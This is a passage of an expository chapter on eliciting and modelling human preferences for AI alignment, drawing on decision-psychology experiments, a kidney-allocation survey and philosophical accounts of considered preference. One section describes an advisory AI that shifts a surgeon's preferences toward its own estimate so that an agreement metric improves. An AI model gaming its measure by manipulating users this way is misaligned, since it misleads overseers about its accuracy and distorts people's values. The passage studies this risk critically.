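People contradict their own answers as well as those of others in their country. The methods described so far mostly treat a person's inconsistency as error in measuring a preference that already existed. Many psychologists argue instead that people often form a preference while answering, so a different question could have produced a different preference.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

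In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between imaginary gambles in pairs like this one.

| Gamble | Possible win | Possible loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

After about an hour of other work, the students imagined owning each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet, and 83% never did.

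No single ranking of the two gambles fits both the choice and the prices. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If those prices are what the gambles are worth to the student, then the student likes the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and likes $4 as much as the safe bet. The student should therefore have chosen the long shot.

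Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could explain the results. They assumed that students truly preferred the safe bet with some probability p, whether choosing or pricing, and sometimes misreported that preference, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Fitting this model to the data gave a value of 0.295 for p × (1 − p), which is impossible because that product can't exceed 0.25. If the product were 0.25, p would be one half, and the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common whatever the error rates, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers.

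A better explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between two gambles don't have that starting point. On average, the students priced long shots $3.56 above their expected payoff and safe bets 7 cents below.

In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and could revise their answers twice. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. The experimenters interviewed 11 students and, if gentler persuasion failed, explained how a trader could exploit them. The trader sells the long shot to the student described above for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and buys back the safe bet for $4. The student has lost $2 and owns neither gamble, so the trader can repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only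 after hearing about the trades, while two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a repeat of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of gambles, 87% of the people who chose the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit the finding by using stronger incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

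Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested where the inconsistency lies by also having people choose between each gamble and a sum of cash. In cases where the sum fell between the person's two prices, only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. Most often, people had overpriced the long shot and would take less cash than they had asked for it. A person's choices therefore usually fit a single ranking, but their prices give a different one.

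The conflict also appears without gambles. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick that programme. Slovic's explanation is that people rely on the most important attribute when they choose, but weigh quantities more carefully when they fill in a matching figure. A surgeon may likewise give life-years more weight when choosing between patients than when stating how many life-years would offset ten years of waiting.

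### From ready answers to basic values

Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) describes a range of views about how fully formed people's values are before anyone asks about them. At one end is the view that people have a ready answer to any question about their values, so an interviewer only has to ask clearly. At the other is the view that people hold a few basic values and must derive everything else from them. In between are views that people have firm values on some matters and partial or conflicting ones on others.

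Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, are close to the second end. They argue that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people work it out by looking for cues, which may be helpful or manipulative. Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides elicitation into specifying the question, understanding its terms, deriving a specific value from basic ones and expressing it. A vague question can therefore produce an unstable answer even if the person's underlying value is firm.

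One person can be at different points on the range for different questions. The surgeon surely knew before any interview that a successful transplant is better than a failed one, but may never have considered how many life-years a year of waiting is worth.

### Prices that hardly depend on quantity

Public agencies often need a monetary value for things that nobody buys, such as clean air, and get it by asking people what they would pay. The answers can change very little with the amount of the good on offer, a problem known as scope insensitivity. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports a study in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction, for example, they would pay $120 for the larger one, so each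 prevented injury per 100,000 would be valued at $25 or $10, depending on which device the survey described.

In another study, people would pay about as much to stop logging in one wilderness area as in three. Other people, told that one or two areas were already protected, would pay just as much to protect the next, which suggests that the first group didn't simply think one area was enough. Simpler questions didn't solve the problem in a large survey about wilderness. People who named their own price would pay 57% more for 57 areas than for one, and those who answered yes or no to a given price would pay 34% more.

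Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people can have strong values without storing them as sums of money. They describe an experiment in which people judged how many times worse or better a death from each of 34 causes was than a standard loss to society. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large. But a death from alcohol averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, or $910,000 and $8,900. The two groups' averages across the 34 causes still correlated at 0.94, which shows that they agreed closely on how bad each death was relative to the others, though not on its dollar value.

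Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should work like architects who help people build a value, not like archaeologists who uncover one, and recommend using the methods of decision analysis. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code" of rules for such work, and say the rules should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction.

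### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested for it in 160 people using a survey of moral opinions. After people rated the statements, a trick clipboard replaced two with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

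Some participants may have trusted their own handwriting over their memory, so the experiment doesn't prove that their first answers reflected no real opinion. But it weakens the endorsement test, because people who accept a reversed version of their own opinion might also accept an inaccurate model of their values, especially if a chatbot has worded it well. A stronger test would show people both the model and its opposite.

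### The same kidney question on different days

All these experiments changed the question or the record of the answer. Keswani and colleagues instead repeated the same questions in their kidney survey. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six recurring cases that were each shown twice, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled to make the cases harder to recognise. In the two easiest cases, seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

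People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would do so about 34% of the time over three sessions, rather than 50%, because six flips usually don't split evenly. So even on the hardest cases, people's answers were much more consistent than coin flips.

A changed answer is not proof of a changed policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a surgeon who picks patient A 40% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 48% of the time, although the weights never move. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They scored agreement as

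(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models fitted to each session | People | Pattern across sessions |
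|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important attribute |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex policy |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many attributes throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most attributes and kept changing their importance |

Changed answers and changed models are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Sixty inconsistent answers give imprecise estimates of eight weights, so the fitted models will differ between sessions even if the person's policy stays the same. The two measures of stability correlated at 0.65, as one would expect if inconsistent answers caused much of the difference between models. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers aren't just random, because they were more common in cases the person found difficult. But random errors around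 fixed weights would produce the same pattern, since a small error can change the answer when two patients' scores are close.

Prediction was worse for the people who were unstable on both measures. With a separate Bradley–Terry neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the group that was stable on both. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random answers.

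Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change when they fitted models to one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the models' errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would cause errors from the start, but it wouldn't make them grow over time.

People could give stable answers without being able to describe their policy. Among those who finished all five sessions, the gap between the importance they said attributes had and the importance fitted from their answers was larger in the two groups with stable answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on few attributes but reported that more were relevant.

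### Telling noise from a change of mind

Suppose the surgeon considers life-years, waiting time and dependents in the first session but only life-years by the fifth. A designer should follow the later answers if the surgeon learned from the comparisons that life-years matter most, but the earlier ones if the surgeon had just found a quick way to finish the survey. In either case, averaging the sessions would give dependents about half their original weight, a policy the surgeon never held. If the answers had instead varied at random, averaging would be right, and using only the last session would discard most of the evidence.

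Different data would support each explanation.

| Why answers change | What to look for | How to fit the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | As many changes within a session as between sessions | Pool all the answers |
| Fatigue | A simpler policy late in each session, with recovery after a break | Give the tired answers less weight |
| A change of mind | A lasting shift that the person can explain | Give recent answers more weight |
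| A preference built from the question | Differences between question formats that persist after averaging many answers | Ask in several formats and have the person resolve the conflicts |

In the kidney survey, each recurring case appeared twice per session, so researchers could compare changes within a session with changes between sessions, although the published stability score pools them. People's policies became simpler across sessions. Ordinary tiredness is a less likely cause, because a typical session lasted only 22 minutes and the sessions were days apart, but people could have grown bored with the survey as a whole.

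Since choices alone can't settle the matter for an individual, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too. The best time to ask is probably when an answer changes, with both answers in view. Even then, choice blindness is a warning that people can produce a good reason for almost anything. (Which of two conflicting answers should count is a separate question, because even a sincere change of mind can be a mistake.)

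The survey covered only days and asked members of the public about hypothetical patients. Surgeons may give more stable answers because they know the subject, and people's values may shift much more over a decade.

### The case for stable values

Baron accepts that people construct many of their answers but argues that there is still something to measure. Someone who values the lives of wild animals may have no idea what preventing an oil spill is worth, because they don't know how many otters it would save. They have to guess, and their guesses will vary even if the value behind them is stable. On this view, the remedy is to give people better information and more time.

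Evidence for stability is strongest when questions are simple or comparative. People rarely changed their minds about the easiest kidney cases, and the two groups who judged causes of death agreed closely on their relative seriousness. Reversals between gambles fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, which suggests that much of the instability comes from translating a value into dollars.

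Experience can also make people's choices more consistent. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals by having people trade gambles repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These people may have learned what the gambles were worth to them, or only that inconsistency was penalized. People asked how much weight waiting time should get in kidney allocation receive no comparable feedback.

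Random variation is compatible with a stable value too. If the surgeon chooses patient B 60% of the time both this year and next, the surgeon has a stable tendency that enough answers will reveal, even though any single answer is unreliable. Preference reversals are harder to dismiss because repeating a question doesn't average out the effect of its format.

A designer can therefore trust a person's judgment about which of two considerations matters more better than any exact exchange rate between them. But elicitation is most useful for hard cases, which often depend on the exchange rate, as the choice between patients A and B did.

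### Systems that change the preferences they learn

An AI system in regular use can also change the preferences it was fitted to. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They also review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. So when an unsure person follows a recommendation, the act of choosing could create some of the preference that later seems to justify the recommendation.

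This can make a bad model look good. Suppose the surgeon gives waiting time a weight of 0.5, but an advisory system estimates 0.3 and ranks patients accordingly. If the surgeon's weight moves a tenth of the way towards the system's estimate each month, it will be about 0.36 after a year. The gap will have shrunk by almost three quarters although the system's estimate hasn't changed, and anyone who measures how often the surgeon agrees with the system will see steady improvement. A system trained to increase agreement would be rewarded for moving the surgeon's weight towards its own estimate.

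To detect the problem, a designer would need the surgeon's answers from before they used the system and a comparison group of surgeons who never used it. More answers from the same surgeon wouldn't be enough, because they would already reflect the system's influence. If only the surgeons who used the system moved towards its estimate, the system probably caused the shift. The designer would need further evidence to decide whether the shift was an improvement, since a system can also change someone's mind by giving them accurate information.

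Kanwal and Tran propose a formal model in which a system's actions affect both the world and the person's preferences. Designers would then judge the system partly by how those preferences change, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system avoided manipulating them. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how much current systems influence preferences.

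They don't oppose all influence, and note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. When a transplant patient wants to stop taking anti-rejection drugs, for example, a chatbot that explains the risk of losing the kidney may change what the patient wants. A rule against changing preferences would forbid that explanation.

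## From immediate answers to considered preferences

The chatbot that warns the transplant patient is easy to defend, because the patient would presumably want the warning after learning its content. That defence appeals to a considered preference, meaning one the person would hold after adequate information and reflection. The same idea would let a designer ignore a surgeon's tired answers, or stop showing Twitter users political posts they didn't want. But the designer needs to know what counts as adequate reflection and what the person would conclude from it.

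### Three accounts of reflection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgments. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person can revise either one, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In its wide form, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

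Peter Railton (1986) appealed instead to an imaginary adviser, a version of the person who has full and vivid knowledge of their situation and reasons without error. On Railton's account, a person's good is what this adviser would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

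Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), used a similar adviser to explain what people have reason to do. Smith's adviser also has desires that fit together, and Smith expected all fully rational people to agree eventually. The adviser may recommend something different from what the adviser would do. Suppose a squash player has just lost and is angry enough to hit the winner. A fully rational version of the player would shake the winner's hand, but would tell the actual player to leave the court.

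Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI system. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they converge.

| Account | Who reflects | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
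| Reflective equilibrium | The actual person | Judgments and principles, until they fit | Principles the person accepts |
| Ideal adviser | An imaginary version of the person | Knowledge and quality of reasoning | Advice for the actual person |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity, as a computer predicts it | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared history | Wishes on which people converge |

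Only reflective equilibrium is something a surgeon could attempt. The other two rely on a prediction about someone who doesn't exist, so researchers can't test it against held-out answers. They could test a much shorter extrapolation, such as a prediction of what the surgeon will say next week after reading past patients' follow-up records.

### Where the accounts are open to attack

A designer who wants a machine to follow a person's considered preferences has to assume three things:

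- reflection would lead the person to a definite answer
- that answer has authority over the person who hasn't yet reflected
- someone can say what good reflection is without already taking sides about values

The answer may not be definite, because it can depend on the order in which the person considers the issues. Suppose the surgeon believes that kidneys should go where they add the most life-years, that a 20-year-old should come before a 70-year-old, and that a disability that shortens life shouldn't count against a patient. If the surgeon thinks about the two ages first, the life-years principle will explain that judgment well, and the surgeon may come to trust it enough to give up the belief about disability. If the surgeon thinks about disability first, the conflict with the principle will be obvious, and the surgeon may replace it with priority for whoever has lived fewer years so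 far, which also puts the 20-year-old first. Both paths end in equilibrium, but if a 30-year-old whose disability shortens life competes with a healthy 35-year-old, the first leads the surgeon to choose the 35-year-old and the second the 30-year-old.

One reply is to rely only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable order of reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a similar rule: the system should hold back where its predictions of people's wishes vary widely. The surgeon would put the 20-year-old first either way, so a machine could act on that. The machine would have no answer about the other pair, and hard cases like that are the main reason to want the surgeon's considered view.

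David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the adviser's authority. Full information about possible lives would have to include what it is like to live them, and Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all of that at once. Someone who knows many ways of life can't also know what it is like to have known only one. An adviser who had experienced far richer lives might also see the actual person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Rosati argued that so much information would change someone's personality, so the adviser would care about different things and the actual person could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should count.

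Smith's distinction between advice and example helps a little, because the adviser considers only what would be good for the person as they are. But it doesn't explain why the person should trust the adviser's idea of good. Rosati later suggested that the conditions of reflection must be ones that the actual person, thinking normally, would accept as giving the answer authority. Lonnie would readily accept correction about milk, but few people would agree in advance to accept whatever they might think after a thousand years of study.

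Describing the conditions also requires value judgments. Someone has to choose what the surgeon sees, and vivid films of life on dialysis would favour patients who have waited longest, while films of failed transplants would favour patients who will do well. A designer could let people choose their own conditions, but a person who thinks loyalty to a tradition matters more than open inquiry will choose conditions that protect the tradition. A neutral procedure is probably impossible, but this matters less for modest corrections. Almost any surgeon would want to know that a file gave the wrong blood type. The further a procedure goes beyond such corrections, the more it depends on its designer's view of what a better person would be like.

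### Removing errors to find the true preference

Economists face a version of this problem because they judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. That standard gives no clear answer when preferences change with the wording of the question. Economists often treat such departures from standard theory as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. For example, if a surgeon tends to pick whichever file is on top, the economist estimates the effect of the file's position and subtracts it.

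Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach quietly assumes two people in one. Inside is a rational agent with stable preferences, and around it is a psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants. Economists who use the approach explain the shell with psychology, but they take the inner agent's rationality for granted and treat its preferences as the person's real interests. (In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.)

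The history of the Allais gambles shows why the objection has force. In 1952 Allais put a version with larger prizes to Leonard Savage, who gave the usual answers even though they violate his own theory. He took a sure $500,000 in the first choice and the gamble on $2.5 million in the second. Later he pictured both choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets. Only tickets 1 to 11 make any difference, and in both choices they offer either $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Savage still wanted the certain money, so he reversed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

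It is hard to say what Savage's error was. Both descriptions gave every prize and probability correctly, and he hadn't miscalculated or given in to temptation. An economist who removed all mistakes of fact, logic and self-control would still find two conflicting preferences. Savage could also have restored consistency by taking the risky option both times. He settled on the safe one because he trusted the choice he made when the problem was described in terms of tickets, but someone else might trust the choice they made under the other description.

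*The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, a purified preference belongs to a coherent set of attitudes, which avoids the strange psychological claim that the preference was hidden inside the person all along. However, several coherent sets may be equally close to the attitudes the person started with, as they were for Savage.

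### What people do when they see the conflict

Savage's reversal suggests asking people which of their own answers was the mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave hypothetical Allais gambles to 29 people, and 59% answered as Savage first had. Those people read an argument for the independence axiom by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read an argument for Allais's side by a fictional Dr A. Given the chance to choose again, most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A was marginally more persuasive. In a second experiment, other people rated both arguments before making any choice. Their ratings leaned towards Allais, but their choices mostly obeyed the axiom. Slovic and Tversky didn't know how to reconcile the two experiments.

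Other economists later repeated the main experiment with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 (53%) obeyed it after reading the argument in its favour. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 (38%) violated it after reading Allais's argument. These changes almost cancelled out, so about 41% of people violated the axiom both before and after. At first, the violations were split about equally between the two directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Many people evidently changed their answers because of what they read, but each had read only one side. A designer who showed everyone the argument for the axiom would have reported that reflection favours it.

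Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by showing people where their choices conflicted with principles they had selected themselves. They showed 110 people, mostly students, simple rules for choosing between lotteries, using coloured circles to represent the lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. They then made 33 lottery choices, including many in which people tend to break such rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. One randomly selected decision determined their pay.

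Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". People selected the axioms as rules they wanted to follow about 85% of the time, and the opposites about 11%. Those who had selected an axiom violated it no less often than those who hadn't (30% of the time compared with 24%, a difference that could be due to chance). The table gives the percentage of conflicts that people resolved in each way. In the remaining few, they changed something else.

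| Rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Keep your choice when an option you rejected disappears | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Keep your choice when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Never take a lottery with worse chances throughout | 29 | 21 | 49 |
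| All six axioms | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Their six opposites | 20 | 35 | 33 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. The bottom row supports this, because people who were merely obedient should also have changed their choices to fit the senseless rules. The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom in Savage's case. In an online version with 500 people, participants resolved 31% of conflicts with independence by changing their choices and 24% by dropping the rule. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while high scorers did each about equally often. If careful thought led people to the axiom, one would expect high scorers to favor keeping it more than low scorers did.

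The conflicts that people left alone are hard to interpret too. Some may be due to tiredness, since people left alone 31% of their first conflicts with an axiom and 40% of their last, though this difference could also be due to chance. Others may reflect a sincere belief that a good rule can have exceptions.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people on the rule about rejected options. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for that rule and transitivity. They suggest the other axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

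Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposites had made the axioms look better than they were. They dropped the opposites, let people revisit all their choices, and used lotteries that give people a reason to break a rule, such as the pair below.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
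| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 with a 20% chance, but lottery 1 pays €9 more often (42% against 38%), so it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. Someone might still choose lottery 2 to avoid the regret of getting nothing in the last column when €30 was available. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept their choices and ultimately rejected the axiom, and as a mistake if the person changed their choices and endorsed it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional. About half of the people fitted a clear category. Of these, 52% had intentionally violated at least one axiom, 24% had made only mistakes, and 24% had violated none.

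The two teams' results differ partly because they chose different lotteries, and neither set of lotteries represents everyday decisions. Together, the results give a designer good reason not to correct inconsistencies automatically. A surgeon who ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A will probably want to fix the ranking, but one who violates the independence axiom may have a reason. The designer should find out before training a system on corrected answers.

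### Helping people think before recording the answer

Some elicitation methods try to build reflection into the procedure. Gregory and colleagues advise designers of surveys that put a price on environmental damage to act as architects of people's values. Instead of asking only for a price, the designers would first find out which attributes matter to people, and then help people weigh them. Gregory and colleagues argue that if the survey helps to create the value, no earlier number exists for the answer to match, so the designers have to defend the process that produced it.

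Gregory and colleagues also want the procedure to reduce refusals. In one earlier study, 35% of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or answered zero, even though they reported on other scales that they valued it strongly. Gregory and colleagues would ask what the improvement is worth and leave out who pays. They would also exclude considerations irrelevant to the decision. People may want to pay more to restore a habitat if a company they detest polluted it, but blame isn't legally part of the habitat's value. Excluding such considerations is sensible when the law has settled what is relevant. But people disagree about whether past drinking should count in allocating kidneys, and excluding it would decide the dispute before anyone had reflected on it. The approach is a proposal, and its criteria describe a good process but don't show that people reach better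 values through it.

*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel) describes two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy, held with members of the West German public. Participants gave their intuitive judgments of the options and also answered the questions needed for a multiattribute model, which combined their values with experts' estimates of the facts. The two sets of answers conflicted substantially. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forums, mostly by moving towards more moderate options.

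The forums show that laypeople can do this work and are comfortable with it. It is less clear why participants moved towards moderation. They may have noticed considerations that their first reactions left out, but they may also have compromised between two conflicting answers or wanted to get along with the group. Keeney and colleagues thought the forums too expensive for large samples and suggested using them with opinion leaders and representatives of interested groups.

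Language models make such conversations much cheaper. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, 2025) used a language model to talk with people as they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. A second model then used each person's conversation to score new behaviour on their behalf. In studies with 30 participants, these scores were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

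Accuracy here means agreement with the participant's own judgments, so the dialogue gave the model better information about what people thought. This doesn't show that the dialogue improved their thinking. The interviews behind the moral graph come closer to testing that by having people judge which value is wiser, but they use persuasive stories, so it's still unclear whether people's thinking improved.

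Researchers can't tell from people's final answers alone whether their judgment improved or merely changed. They could start people from opposite first answers, or give them interviewers who lean in opposite directions, and see whether they converge. They could also come back a month later and show people their old and new answers without saying which is which. If the surgeon still picks the new answer and can name a fact or a patient that the old one overlooked, that is decent evidence of improvement, because a surgeon who was only worn down by the questions would probably do neither.

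### Values that don't fit on one scale

Eliciting considered preferences may still be the wrong goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences, however well considered, leave out much of what people value. People construct preferences from reasons and values, using what philosophers call "thick" concepts, such as fairness, cruelty and dignity, which both describe something and judge it. A surgeon might prefer patient B because it would be unfair to pass over someone who has waited six years. The same idea of fairness also covers queue-jumping, bribes and lost paperwork. If a machine has only a number representing the surgeon's preference, it has no basis for deciding what to do when a clerk's mistake has cut four years from a patient's recorded wait.

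A utility model can include fairness as an attribute, with the surgeon or a language model scoring how fair each allocation is. But the analyst must first learn what the surgeon means by "fair" before weighing the attributes, and a list of preferred patients isn't enough to learn that from.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. In a standard argument for this, the surgeon can't rank patients A and B, and still can't when a slightly better operation would give A another half a life-year. If A and B had been exactly equal, the improvement would have put A ahead. So they weren't equal, and neither was better than the other. The surgeon's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

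Suppose each life-year and each dependent counts for 1 point, and the surgeon considers any weight from half a point to 1 point reasonable for a year of waiting.

| Points per year of waiting | Patient A | Patient A, better operation | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 14 | 14.5 | 15 |

The better version of operation A beats the ordinary one at every weight in the range, so the surgeon prefers it. Neither version beats B at every weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such representations, including utilities with several components or with intervals instead of single numbers. They consider ordinary reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

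The traditional objection is that people with gaps in their rankings can be exploited. The surgeon might switch from A with the better operation to B, since neither option is better, and then from B to A with the ordinary operation, for the same reason. Each switch looks harmless, but together they lose half a life-year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. The surgeon only has to remember what was on offer and refuse any option that is worse than an earlier one at every weight.

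The best defense of utility models is that somebody has to get the kidney. A hospital that gives it to B rather than to A with the ordinary operation acts as if a year of waiting were worth at least three quarters of a life-year, whatever the surgeon feels about comparing them. It is better to state that figure openly, so people can dispute it, than to leave it hidden in individual decisions. This defense still holds if the values are incommensurable, but the figure is then the hospital's choice from the range of weights that the surgeon's values allow. An analyst who reports it as the surgeon's own weight claims a precision that the surgeon might never reach, even with more reflection. The analyst could instead keep the range, let the system act when every weight in it leads to the same choice, and send the other cases to people.

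Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and negotiated by the people affected, rather than anyone's preferences. They describe their paper as a broad critical review and don't claim to settle each question it raises. The proposal fits kidney allocation well, since a surgeon's considered preference might be to save a friend, and a hospital's system should ignore that. Someone would still have to elicit judgments, but by asking the surgeon "which patient should this hospital's rule favour?" instead of "which patient would you choose?", which invites everything the surgeon cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training methods treat a rater's opinion about whether an answer meets a standard as a record of what the rater wants.
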